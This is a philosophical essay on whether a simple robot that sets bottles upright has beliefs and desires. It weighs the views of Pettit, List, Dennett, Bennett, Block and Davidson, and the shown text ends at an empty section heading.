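# Whether simple robots with only first-order beliefs and desires have intentional states

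## A simple robot, its specification and the question

An intentional state is a state that is about something. The belief that the earth moves is about the earth, and the hope that it will rain is about the weather. People often explain one another's actions by such states, as when they say that a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is tea there. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether machines also have intentional states. A very simple robot is a convenient test case because its builder knows what went into it and nobody supposes that it reflects on its own thoughts.

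Here "intentional" does not mean "on purpose". Someone who believes that it is raining is in an intentional state without intending to do anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett capitalized the word in *Intentional Systems* (1971) to distinguish it from the narrower notion of intentional action.

### The upright robot

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that organised groups, such as companies and states, can be agents in their own right. Their motivating example of an agent was a robot, as List later noted in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Pettit describes the robot again in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). Its goal is to set certain objects upright on a flat surface, such as a table top. Its receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the table and register which are standing and which are lying on their sides.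 When a bottle is on its side, the robot has to reach it and raise it, presumably using wheels to move, mechanisms to grasp and levers to lift. Bottles differ in size and shape and lie at different distances and in different directions, so no single fixed movement would work for all of them.

The variety of arrangements matters to Pettit's argument. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, yet he finds it implausible to call the plant an agent because it adjusts only to the sun's changing angle. The robot's purpose is just as narrow, but unlike the sunflower, it adjusts its behaviour to each new arrangement of the table. To do that, it must in some sense register what the arrangement is.

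The robot can also fail. Certain lighting may mislead it about an object's position, and at the edge of the table it may knock a bottle to the floor while trying to raise it. For Pettit, such failures don't stop the robot from being an agent, because he requires the system to be reliable only when circumstances are "normal by independent criteria".

A specification is the designer's statement of what the robot should do in the situations the designer considered. The one below is an example invented for this report.

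1. Scan the table continually.
2. If an object lies on its side, go to it and raise it until it stands.
3. If every object stands, stay still.
4. Work in normal indoor light and with a charged battery.

The fourth line gives the conditions under which the robot is meant to work, so a robot that rolls past a fallen bottle in the dark may still have the goal of setting bottles upright. The edge of the table is a harder case because none of the four lines mentions it. Excusing a failure there requires a reason other than the failure itself. If every failure could add an exception to the list, any machine would count as having any goal, which is presumably why Pettit wants the criteria to be independent.

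### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Beliefs and desires are the two intentional states that matter most for the robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* treats them as the leading members of two families of states, belief-like and desire-like, which differ in their direction of fit, a distinction it traces to work by Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit. Like an assertion, it is supposed to match the world, and it is true if it does. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit. As with a command, the world is supposed to come to match it, and it is satisfied if that happens.

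Suppose the robot's receptors put it into a state, B, which in normal light arises only when a bottle is lying on its side at the left of the table. Suppose it also has a lasting state, D, which keeps it working until every object is upright. Either state can fail to match the table, but the remedies differ. If a trick of the light produces B while the bottle is standing, the fault is in B, and a second scan should correct it. If a bottle has fallen, the table does not match D, but nothing is wrong with D, and the remedy is to lift the bottle. If a designer instead made D change after each fall to match the table, the robot would never move. B is therefore the candidate for a belief and D the candidate for a desire.

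The robot could still have D after its work is done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some theorists distinguish standing attitudes, which a person keeps while doing other things, from occurrent ones, which are shaping behaviour at the moment. A robot at rest among upright bottles would have D as a standing state. Its stillness alone is poor evidence that it wants nothing, since the third line of the specification requires it to stay still in that situation.

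Pettit's formula, which he calls Humean after the philosopher David Hume, is that an agent reliably forms beliefs and reliably acts according to them to fulfil its desires. Deceptive lighting makes belief formation unreliable, and the accident at the table's edge makes action unreliable. List is a little more guarded. He requires an intentional agent to have representational and motivational states and to act on them, but he puts "beliefs" and "desires" in quotation marks when he says that these states encode them.

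"Specification" can mean either a state of the robot or the text that describes what the robot is meant to do. Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, summarises List and Pettit's account as requiring a system to intervene when its environment fails to match a "motivating specification", which is a state of the system. For the robot, that state would be D. The four numbered lines are a text written by the designer, who presumably hoped that D would have the content the text describes. Whether D has that content depends on what the designer built.

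### First-order and second-order systems

Dennett classifies intentional systems by what their beliefs and desires are about. Williams quotes Dennett's definitions in the university lecture slides *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, both its own and others'. One example in the slides is a politician who raises tuition fees because he believes that a colleague wants him to, which is a second-order belief because it is about a desire.

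The upright robot, if it has beliefs at all, is a first-order system. Its specification covers only objects, positions, the light and the battery. A state that registers a low battery is about the robot itself, but it is still first-order because it is not about a belief or desire. The same is true of a state that registers dim light and makes the robot scan twice. To be second-order, the robot would need a state about a belief or desire, which the specification does not include. Such a state might represent that the robot's belief about the left-hand bottle is probably false, or that the owner wants this particular bottle left lying down.

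### Three ways of predicting the robot

Dennett introduced his three "stances" as strategies for predicting a chess-playing computer. All three apply to the robot.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who knows the charge in the battery, the weight of the bottle and the friction between wheels and table can work out whether the robot will move and whether its grip will hold. This works in principle for every system, but people use it mostly for breakdowns, and Dennett observes that it is the only stance from which one can predict a malfunction.

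Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that each part will work as designed. The receptors will detect a fallen object, the wheels will carry the robot to it and the levers will raise it. Predicting this doesn't require knowing whether the wheels are rubber or steel, but the prediction fails if a part breaks.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Suppose that a bottle has fallen behind a standing cup and the robot's receptors have scanned both. The robot ought to believe that the bottle is down and that the cup is in the way, and it ought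 to want the bottle upright and the cup to stay upright. The predictor concludes that it will go round the cup. Dennett keeps the list of beliefs short by attributing the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Under this rule, the predictor attributes to the robot a belief about the bottle's position but none about the colour of its label.

The prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the robot is well designed as well as intact. If the designer never thought about obstacles, the robot may drive straight into the cup even though every part works. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that weaknesses and lapses in the design can make such predictions fail, just as malfunctions can make design-stance predictions fail.

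People can change stance as their purposes change. Dennett's examples were the opponent, the redesigner and the repairman of the chess computer. The robot's counterparts would be a visitor watching the table, the engineer revising the program and the technician replacing a motor. Dennett held that the best chess programs of his day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The bottle-raising robot is far simpler, so its designer can predict what it does without talking about beliefs. This makes it less obvious that such talk describes anything real.

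### Specification, program and behaviour

Dennett counts a computer's program as part of its design. For the robot, it helps to distinguish the program from the specification, and both from the behaviour an observer sees. The specification covers the situations that the designer considered. The program is the mechanism that the designer built, and it produces some behaviour in every situation the robot meets, even if that behaviour is to do nothing. Nowak (2018), in *plans, autonomies, obligations*, a set of slides on a robot that moves blocks, distinguishes behaviour from a plan. A plan to move a block from one location to another is in the robot's head, while the behaviour is a fragment of the observable world, with the block first in one location and later in the other.

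Two imaginary programs show why the separation matters. The first measures each object and treats it as lying on its side if it is wider than it is high. The second compares each object with stored outlines of fallen bottles, cups and glasses and ignores anything that doesn't match. On a table that holds only tall bottles and glasses, both programs meet the specification, and an observer would see no difference in their behaviour.

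Now someone puts a shallow bowl on the table. It can rest with its rim up or down, but it has no upright position as a bottle does. The first program classes the bowl as a fallen object because it is wider than it is high, so the robot goes over and tries to raise it, perhaps until the battery runs out. With the second program, the robot stays where it is. The specification does not settle which result is correct, because its second line applies to objects lying on their sides and its third to standing objects, and the bowl is not clearly either. A gap is a situation like this one, which the robot can encounter but for which the specification does not determine what it should do.

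Gaps are likely to be common when designers work at a high level of description. In agent-based programming, as Williams describes it, the designer writes a very abstract specification and a control mechanism determines what to do. The shorter and more abstract the specification, the more the robot's behavior depends on the mechanism.

### Two questions

The bowl raises two questions about the robot. The first is whether it has beliefs and desires at all, and the second is what it believes and wants when it meets something its specification never mentioned. Watching the robot isn't enough to answer the second question. An observer who sees it push at the bowl still has to decide whether it wants the bowl upright, mistakes the bowl for a fallen cup, or has no attitude to the bowl and is just applying a measuring rule outside the range it was written for. Which of these descriptions could be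 true depends on whether the robot has beliefs and desires.

If the robot has no intentional states, it does not want anything done with the bowl. There are facts about what its program will make it do and what its designer would have liked, but "it wants the bowl upright" is at most a figure of speech. Some writers who speak freely of a machine's goals hold a similar view. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, borrows List and Pettit's account of agency but warns that attributing motivational states to a thermostat should not suggest that it wants anything. List allows that some systems of limited capacity may be better viewed as advanced tools than as genuinely autonomous agents.

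Dennett's position more readily allows that the robot has beliefs. In 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. On that view, the robot has whatever beliefs and desires about the bowl best predict its behaviour, and there may be no single best set. Dennett concedes that reasoning from a system's beliefs and desires yields a decision in many cases but not all. A rational agent whose goal is to keep bottles, cups and glasses upright has no obvious best way to treat a bowl.

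A third answer is that the robot has beliefs because it has inner states that represent the table. Someone who holds this view has a reason to open the machine and find out which state the bowl produces. In the first imaginary program, the bowl produces the same state as a fallen bottle, and one could argue that the robot falsely believes that something has fallen over. The second program has no such state. Even after inspecting the machine, the inquirer would still have to say whether the state is about fallen objects or merely objects wider than they are high. These would be different beliefs, even if a single mechanism could serve for both.

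Pettit's discussion of groups suggests a limit on all such answers. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning, and asks what the same group would have done had they been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. He argues that nothing in how the group is organised answers that question, or even gives reason to believe it has a determinate answer. For a company, by contrast, there is a fact about how it would adjust its attitudes in other circumstances, as long as it is organised to cope with them, though that fact is indeterminate in certain ways. The robot resembles the company when the table holds bottles and the beach group when the table holds a bowl. The comparison is imperfect because the robot, unlike the strangers, has a program. There is therefore always a fact about what the robot would do with the bowl, but it does not follow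 that there is a fact about what it would want.

The answer to the second question can also affect the answer to the first. If the robot could handle only one kind of bottle in one place, and any change left it with no attitude that anyone could name, it would look much like the sunflower. The case for saying it had beliefs about even that bottle would then be weak.

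## Tests for having beliefs and desires

The argument that the upright robot has beliefs and desires has two premises. The first is that any system whose organisation makes it pursue goals according to representations of its surroundings has beliefs and desires. The second is that the robot is organised in this way.

In this functional argument, a state counts as a belief or desire because of what it does in the system, whether it is in nerve cells or in a memory chip. The argument does not depend on consciousness. List, who defines agency in this functional way, discusses conscious machines separately and considers them very hypothetical. People who reject the first premise set further requirements for having beliefs. Donald Davidson required a believer to have the concept of belief, while John Searle and Fred Dretske asked whether a machine's states mean anything apart from what a designer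 takes them to mean. Others accept the first premise but doubt that such a simple machine has enough organisation to satisfy it.

### What the robot would need

List's three conditions for being an intentional agent are that the system has representational states, has motivational states and can act on its environment on the basis of both. In the robot, state B would meet the first condition and state D the second. A machine would fail the third if it had a camera that recorded every fallen bottle and an arm that swept across the table every ten minutes, whatever the camera had recorded. The record would be accurate and the arm might raise a few bottles, but the record would not affect what the arm did, so the machine would not be acting on a belief.

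A machine can also behave differently in different states without having a goal. The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime. If a customer puts in a nickel, the machine enters a second state, in which it sells a Coke for one more nickel. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects that there is nothing the machine does in that state because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel. D is a better candidate for a desire, since it makes the robot do whatever its scans indicate will get the bottle upright.

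Pettit adds that the representation must keep shaping the behaviour. Suppose a visitor stands the bottle up while the robot is on its way. If the robot's state changes and it turns to the next fallen bottle, the representation is guiding it. If it drives on and grasps where the bottle was lying, the scan merely triggered a fixed routine. Pettit does not require the representation to take a particular form, so it could be a map of the table, a list of coordinates or something cruder.

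Dennett's criterion, in the wording List quotes, is that an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. It doesn't mention inner states. The word "voluminously" excludes trivial successes. Someone can predict that a stone will stay where it is by saying that it wants to, but this gives only one prediction, and any behaviour fits some goal. The robot's desire for upright objects, together with the beliefs its scans give it, gives a different prediction for each arrangement of objects on the table. "Usefully" is harder to apply because it seems to depend on who is predicting. A visitor who has never seen the program may have no better method than the intentional stance, but the designer, who knows the program, has a better one.

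List argues, in discussing companies and states, that people have a provisional justification for believing an entity has a property if they cannot explain its behaviour without ascribing that property to it. Physicists have this kind of reason for believing in electromagnetic fields. The argument supports treating firms as agents, because economists explain their behaviour as seeking profit, but not a random collection of pedestrians, because treating it as an agent explains nothing. The robot fits List's definition of an agent, but the argument gives less support for ascribing beliefs to it than to a firm, because the robot's designer can explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

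### Pettit's three tests

In *The Reality of Group Agents* (2009), Pettit proposed three tests that require more of a system than successful prediction: systematic perturbability, contextual resilience and variable realisation.

Systematic perturbability means that the system's failures have identifiable causes. The robot does well on this test, since an observer can trace its mistakes to the lighting or to the edge of the table, and can check whether the lighting is responsible by moving the lamp. A machine that raised bottles on some days and ignored them on others, for no identifiable reason, would fail. But the test does not exclude much. A heating system, one of Pettit's contrast cases, also has failures that can be explained, since a candle under the thermostat will keep the heating off in a cold room.

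A system has contextual resilience if its pattern of goal-directed behaviour persists when the situation changes. The sunflower does poorly on this test because it only follows the sun. The robot copes with many arrangements of bottles, and it also goes round a cup if its designer provided for obstacles. Its resilience does not extend to the shallow bowl.

Resilience includes revising attitudes as well as movements. In his 2023 paper, Pettit borrows the term "kinematics" from decision theory for the basis on which an agent updates its attitudes when circumstances change. The robot has a modest kinematics, since a new scan replaces its old belief about the left-hand bottle and the new belief redirects its wheels. Pettit also expects a group agent's attitudes to form an interconnected web, in which a change to one affects others. The robot's web is small. Learning that a bottle is behind a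 cup should affect its route and perhaps which bottle it raises first, but there is little else for the belief to affect.

Variable realisation requires that the same attitude can work through different inner states. Suppose the robot can detect a fallen green bottle by its colour and a fallen clear one by the feel of its side against a bumper. The two bottles leave different traces in the robot's memory, but either trace makes it go and lift the bottle, so it makes sense to say that in both cases the robot believes a bottle is down. A simple heating system doesn't meet this requirement, because the same strip of metal bends in the same way each time the system "believes" that the room is cold.

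The upright robot's design determines whether it passes this third test. One of the two imaginary programs described earlier treats any object wider than it is tall as fallen. A robot running that program would take the same measurement of every object and store the result in the same form. It would succeed with many arrangements of bottles but realise its belief in only one way.

### The Sphex wasp

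Pettit's remaining contrast case is the Sphex, a digger wasp that has become the standard example of a creature without contextual resilience. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in 1963, and Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. This supposedly happened forty times on one occasion, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

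Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dropped the inspection after a few trials and dragged the cricket in. Wasps at a third site repeated the inspection every time. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she broke the routine after four to seven repetitions. The book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

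Jane Brockmann published a more systematic version of the experiment in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and planned to move each one's prey to fifteen different positions around the nest. According to Keijzer, twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey into the nest, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke it.

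The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn a new way of turning. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope try six times to grab her caterpillar after turning at the nest opening, each time too slowly. On the seventh attempt she seized it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

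The wasp in the story is therefore best treated as an imaginary animal. It still illustrates what a lack of resilience would be, but real digger wasps differ between colonies and between individuals, and some of them stop repeating the routine. Repetition alone also doesn't show that a creature has no goal. If a visitor knocks over the same bottle forty times, the upright robot will raise it forty times, as a robot that wants bottles upright should. Repetition counts against the robot only if it could have done something better and its scans gave it the information to do so, for example if it rammed the same cup forty times on the way to the bottle.

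### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to machines much simpler than the robot. He argued that doing so is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about a machine's state. His simplest example was the thermostat, which may believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things of largely unknown structure. McCarthy wanted to consider mental qualities one at a time, because a definition of mind that included most human qualities would exclude all existing machines, and one would then learn nothing about those machines from ordinary psychology.

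Bennett argues that a belief-desire account of the thermostat is false, although he accepts that it illustrates how belief and desire fit together. On this account, the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it, and so closes the switch. In Bennett's example, the goal is to keep the room close to 68 degrees. The switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and a single kind of causal chain explains why. Anyone who knows this can explain everything the thermostat does without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett thinks that when one physical account covers the same behaviour as one mental account, the physical account should prevail.

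He generalises the point into a "unity condition". A system has genuine beliefs and desires only if two things are true of some class of its inputs and outputs:

- A single mental account covers the class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- No single mechanical generalisation covers the class.

An animal that hunts rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and that runs, digs, leaps or keeps still as needed, probably meets the condition. Each movement has its own physical explanation, but no single physical explanation covers all the hunting episodes and nothing else the animal does, whereas its desire for food does. Bennett thinks we also need to attribute that desire to the animal to predict that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

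Bennett uses a chameleon catching flies as an example of an animal that could turn out to fail the test. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to think that flicking out its tongue will catch it. But suppose biologists find a simple causal link, in which the fly's nearness triggers the tongue and its location sets the tongue's direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he counts that reaction as evidence for his view.

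Davidson objected that, as he read Bennett, a creature could lose its claim to beliefs because someone had discovered its mechanism. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that it is wrong to deny intentions to a creature merely because it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that this depends on what "one way" means. If one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, he is content to say that the creature has no thoughts about its food. If many different sensory clues lead to the same movement, the creature satisfies his condition, and he and Peacocke do not disagree.

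McCarthy conceded that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, so he could accept that one can describe a thermostat without them. Bennett, however, objects that "it thinks the room is cold" groups the thermostat's actions exactly as "the temperature has fallen to 66" does, so the mental description reveals no pattern that the physical description misses. This objection does not depend on whether we could in principle do without talk of beliefs, since Bennett allows that physics and chemistry may account for every human movement too. He seems right about the simplest thermostats, and his point explains why people who say that a thermostat has beliefs often sound as if they are joking.

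### How many mechanisms does the robot have?

The same objection may apply to the upright robot. Bennett treats situations as being of one kind if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, and the size, distance and direction of a bottle seem to be parameters. A robot that measures these quantities and puts them into one formula for moving its wheels and arm responds to bottles as the chameleon responds to flies. It could handle thousands of arrangements with only one mechanism, and so meet Pettit's demand for flexibility while failing Bennett's unity condition.

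A more elaborate robot would do better. It might find green bottles with a camera, clear ones by touch and bottles hidden behind a jug by the sound of their fall. It might lift light bottles by the neck and lever heavy ones up against the wall. The inputs would then have little in common except that each is evidence of a fallen bottle, and the movements little except that each tends to get one upright. Bennett calls such kinds "evidential" and "instrumental", and distinguishes them from sensory and motor kinds, which are defined by the inputs and movements themselves. He requires variety only in the inputs, so a robot with three ways of finding a bottle and one way of raising it could meet his requirement, provided that no single mechanism lay behind all three ways of finding it.

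Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree. A system with one mechanism fails it, a system with thousands meets it, and for many systems in between, he considers talk of beliefs "permissible but not very good". He does not say that three mechanisms would be enough. The elaborate robot is among the systems in between.

It is also unclear where to count the mechanisms. The camera, the bumper and the microphone might all write to the same place in the robot's memory, which then starts the lifting routine. There are three mechanisms if we count from the sensors but only one if we count from the memory. It would be strange to hold the shared memory state against the robot, because we would expect a belief to be a state that different kinds of evidence can produce and that then guides action. Bennett himself suggests that real thinking may require some physical overlap between the inner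 routes that serve the same goal. Counting from the sensors is therefore the fairest way to apply his condition.

Even a large collection of mechanisms is not enough if they came together by accident. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows with a ward system of government. Their having ward systems does not explain why he hates Detroit or give any reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he encounters. In the same way, if a system just happened to contain many mechanisms that brought about G, we could not predict anything new by saying that it had G as a goal.

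Because the robot has a designer, this objection does not apply to it. Bennett says that the missing explanation can come from evolution or from a designer who included the mechanisms so that the creature would get G. Someone who has seen the elaborate robot find bottles by sight and by touch has some reason to expect that it can also find them in ways not yet observed, since its designer was trying to build a machine that finds bottles. Bennett therefore treats the robot's design as part of what makes it reasonable to explain its behaviour by beliefs, whereas some critics take the design to count against its having them.

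### Right behaviour from the wrong source

The tests so far mainly concern what a system does. Two thought experiments suggest that a system could behave as these tests require and still have no beliefs of its own, because its behaviour comes from the wrong source.

Peacocke's marionette, from *Sense and Content* (1983), is a body that behaves like an ordinary person but whose movements are directed by a remote controller. In a bottle-raising version, a hidden operator would watch the table through a camera and steer the robot with a joystick. A visitor could predict the robot very well from the intentional stance, but the beliefs guiding its behaviour would be the operator's. This case is consistent with the functional argument, since the robot's own organisation does not produce the behaviour.

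The marionette is disqualified from having beliefs and desires because its human operator has goals of her own and could decide to leave the bottles lying down, not because she controls it from a distance. Suppose the designer moves the robot's program from a chip in its body to a computer in the next room and connects the two by radio. The same states still register the bottles and direct the wheels. It would be odd if the robot lost its beliefs because its program now runs in another room. The sensible conclusion is that the robot has become a larger system with parts in two rooms, and that the whole system has the beliefs if anything does.

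Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses using a look-up table. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and produces the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

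A common reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine because its look-up table would be too large. This reply is weaker for a simple robot. If the robot's table top is divided into 100 squares, and there are three types of object that can each stand upright or lie in one of eight directions, a single object can be in 100 × 3 × 9 = 2,700 different conditions. An engineer could store a sequence of movements for each, so a look-up robot is practical if the table top never holds more than one object. But ten objects in ten different squares can be arranged in about 3.6 × 10²⁷ ways, which is far too many to list.

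Pettit's three tests do not clearly exclude the one-object version. Poor light would make it select the wrong entry from its list, so its failures would have identifiable causes. It would deal with every position and direction on the list. It might even pass the test of variable realisation too easily, since hundreds of separate entries would each function as a belief that a bottle is down. But it lacks a state that these cases share. If the owner replaced the glass bottles with heavier ones, the engineer might have to rewrite the entries one by one, whereas in a robot with a general lifting routine, changing one number might be enough.

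Descartes argued that no machine could act as well as a human being in all the situations of life, because it would need a separate physical arrangement for each action. Bennett agrees that a physical system needs a distinct mechanism for each rule about what to do in a given situation, but he denies that this rules out a thinking machine. He holds that a thinking creature just is a tight cluster of a great many mechanisms, and that two mechanisms can share most of their material.

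Bennett also considers "frozen" animals, which have a rich stock of responses but cannot learn. They cope well until their surroundings change in a relevant way, and then they are helpless. He doubts that such animals exist, but he holds that one could explain and predict their behaviour by their goals, and that the same is true of frozen creatures made by a designer. On his view, a robot's having had every response fixed in advance does not rule out its having beliefs and desires.

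A designer can fix a robot's responses in advance without listing them. The program that measures each object determines what the robot will do with a bottle at any point on the table, but it calculates the response from a few quantities. Block's argument applies to a machine that only retrieves answers someone else has worked out. The one-object look-up robot comes close to this. Its entries also differ mostly in position and direction, so Bennett could object that a simple formula would cover nearly all of them. The robot is a poor candidate for having beliefs, but its inability to learn has little to do with the reason. Bennett presents his conditions as necessary but never as sufficient, so he too can reject a machine whose inner workings are of the wrong kind.

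### Where the threshold lies

Pettit does not say how much flexibility is enough. The 2009 tests do not specify how many situations the pattern must persist across, or how many inner states must be able to realise an attitude. In 2023 Pettit asked only that the variations be more significant, "intuitively", than changes in the angle of the sun. He also allowed that an agent could have just one goal. These conditions exclude the sunflower and include the upright robot, but they leave many cases in between undecided, such as heating systems with several sensors, wasps and floor cleaners.

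Other philosophers would set a higher threshold. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, asks that an agent be able to get round obstacles, revise its information rationally and have desires that work together with that information. A well-built upright robot might do all of this. She also asks for some independence from desires given by a designer or biology. If the designer installed the desire and only the environment can suppress it, she says, the creature looks more like a "site" of causal processes than a source of them. The upright robot fails this condition because it cannot set aside its goal of keeping objects upright. Adding chance would not obviously help. O'Brien imagines a computer with an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it, and she doubts that the computer itself would be in control.

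O'Brien's conditions, however, are for being an intentional agent, which requires more than having intentional states. She is willing to suppose that bees have states about nectar that guide their flight, but still asks whether they are agents. Someone could accept all her conditions and still say that the robot believes a bottle is down and wants it upright, even though it is not the source of its actions in the way a person is. Philosophers are still discussing where the lower limit of agency lies. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms.

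For beliefs and desires alone, Bennett's condition is the most informative of these tests because it focuses on how the robot works. It counts against a robot that applies one formula to one kind of measurement, and it is easier to meet for a robot with several independent ways to detect that a bottle has fallen. Both kinds of robot could satisfy the same four-line specification, so the specification alone does not settle whether a robot built to it has beliefs.

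## Whether an agent must be able to think about its own beliefs

Donald Davidson held that nothing has beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and that only creatures with a language have that concept. If he was right, the upright robot has no beliefs, however many ways it has of finding a fallen bottle. Nothing else belongs to Dennett's class of first-order intentional systems either, because anything with beliefs also has beliefs about beliefs.

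### Davidson's argument

Davidson developed the argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) without setting it out in numbered steps. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it from the two papers. With one of her premises split in two, it runs:

1. A system that has desires, hopes or any other attitudes also has beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a system must grasp that the belief could be mistaken.
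3. To grasp that is to have the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief, a system must have a language and interpret what others say.
5. Therefore, a system without a language has no beliefs, desires or other attitudes.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Davidson uses "language" to mean the ability to express one's thoughts and to understand the speech and attitudes of others. A loudspeaker that played the words "bottle down" whenever state B occurred would not give the robot a language in this sense. The first premise also implies that if B is not a belief, D is not a desire.

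The conclusion is surprising because Davidson thought a creature has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Much animal behaviour is easy to interpret this way, and so is the robot's. Roskies points out that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who stayed silent, so Davidson needs an independent reason for treating speech as special. His strongest candidate for that reason is the link between having beliefs and having the concept of belief.

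### Being mistaken and knowing it

A belief must at least be capable of being wrong. State B meets this requirement, since deceptive light can make it false. Davidson's second premise sets a stronger requirement, that the robot understand that B might be wrong.

Davidson supported the premise by appealing to surprise. In his example, as the blog Notes from the Wired retells it, someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find none, while someone who had no such belief is not. Davidson thought that surprise involves noticing a contrast between what one believed and what is true, and that noticing this requires a belief about a belief. He concluded that to have any attitude at all "it is necessary to have the concept of a belief".

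Roskies replies with experiments on infants. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies interprets the longer look as surprise at a mismatch between the world and the infant's representation of it. Since five-month-olds do not speak, she concludes that surprise does not require language.

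This reply may be hasty. The robot's memory might list the left-hand bottle as standing while a new scan shows it lying down. A designer can make the robot stop and scan for longer whenever the two differ. To do this, the robot only has to compare two records of the bottle, neither of which is about a belief. If the infants' longer look works in the same way, it is not surprise in Davidson's sense and does not refute him.

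Even so, the coin example does not establish Davidson's premise. It shows that surprise requires a belief, since the man who had no belief about the coin was not surprised. Davidson needs the converse, that having a belief requires the capacity for surprise. The example does not rule out a creature that has beliefs, replaces them when they turn out wrong, and never notices that it had been wrong.

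An error can matter to a system that doesn't understand it, which answers a better argument for the premise. According to that argument, if the robot has no grasp of error, only the people watching have a standard by which B is wrong. A visitor calls B false because she takes it to be about the bottle, whereas in the robot one state just follows another. But when the robot closes its grip on empty air, the mistake has kept it from reaching its goal, and it scans again and replaces B. One can still doubt that the goal is the robot's own, since a designer put it there, but beliefs about beliefs would not settle that doubt.

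### Whether the concept of belief requires language

"The concept of belief" can also mean something richer than a sense that things may not be as they seem. Developmental psychologists test for this richer concept by asking whether a child can attribute to someone else a belief that the child knows to be false. Most of them think children cannot do this until they are about four.

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails on this richer reading whichever way the evidence turns out. Children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If they lack the concept of belief until they are four, one can have beliefs without it. Some psychologists, including Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, have argued from non-verbal tests that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the concept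 does not require language. Roskies accepts that the infant findings can be reinterpreted, but doing so brings back the problem of young children who have beliefs without the concept. She thinks Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid.

Davidson also tied thought to communication through what he called triangulation. A child and a teacher respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, explains that for Davidson this sharing determines which of the many causes of the child's response the child is thinking about. Davidson saw no grounds for choosing one cause over another in a creature that never communicates. The robot's state B has several causes, including the bottle, the light it reflects and the signal from the receptor, and Davidson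 would ask what makes B about the bottle rather than one of the others.

Roskies raises two objections to triangulation. The first is that two creatures can respond to an object and to each other by acting together, without speaking. Two upright robots that lifted a heavy bottle together, each adjusting its grip to the other's, would seem to form the required triangle. The second is that a creature must already take its partner to be part of an external world before the partner can help it discover that there is one. Triangulation might still help determine what a thought is about, but it gives little support to the claim that thought needs words.

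Couto argues that Davidson never meant to deny that creatures without language think, only that anyone could ever confirm that they do. On this reading, describing the robot as believing that a bottle is down may help predict its behavior, but that is no evidence that the description is literally true. This reading is easier to accept than the claim that the robot has no beliefs. However, it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's statement about what having any attitude requires, because that statement concerns what a creature must be like, not what observers can find out.

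### Beliefs that are hard to put into words

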